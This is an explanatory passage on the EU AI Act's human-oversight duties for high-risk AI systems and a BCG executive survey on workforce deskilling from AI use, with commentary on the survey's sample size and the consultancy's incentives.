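Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

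Article 14 does not require anyone to keep the ability to do the job without the system. Article 26 comes closer, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a recruiter, that presumably includes knowing how to judge an application. But the article does not say how to test competence or how much practice people need, so an employer could appoint an experienced recruiter and not notice if her judgement declined over the following years. Payroll and coding agents probably do not count as high-risk in most cases, so organisations that use them would not have these duties.

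### How many firms have a plan?

Few firms seem to have adopted such remedies by choice. BCG surveyed 70 senior executives around the world for the article by Goel and colleagues that it published in June 2026. Half said they were already seeing deskilling, by which BCG means the erosion of skills, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or had started targeted initiatives, and a third had never explicitly discussed the subject.

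One in ten here means seven of 70 companies. The article does not explain how BCG chose the executives, and even with a random sample, the true share could be between about 5% and 19%. BCG also sells advice on workforces and AI, so it benefits if executives worry about deskilling.

An initiative may also be too limited. One US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest in which teams build working prototypes without AI. The contest gives people some practice at solving problems, but it does not show whether anyone could restart the company's billing system.

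BCG's finding that few firms have a plan is more credible than its finding that half are losing skills. Executives are likely to know whether their company has a plan, but much less likely to know what their staff can still do without AI. BCG asked executives for their impressions and did not test anyone's skills.
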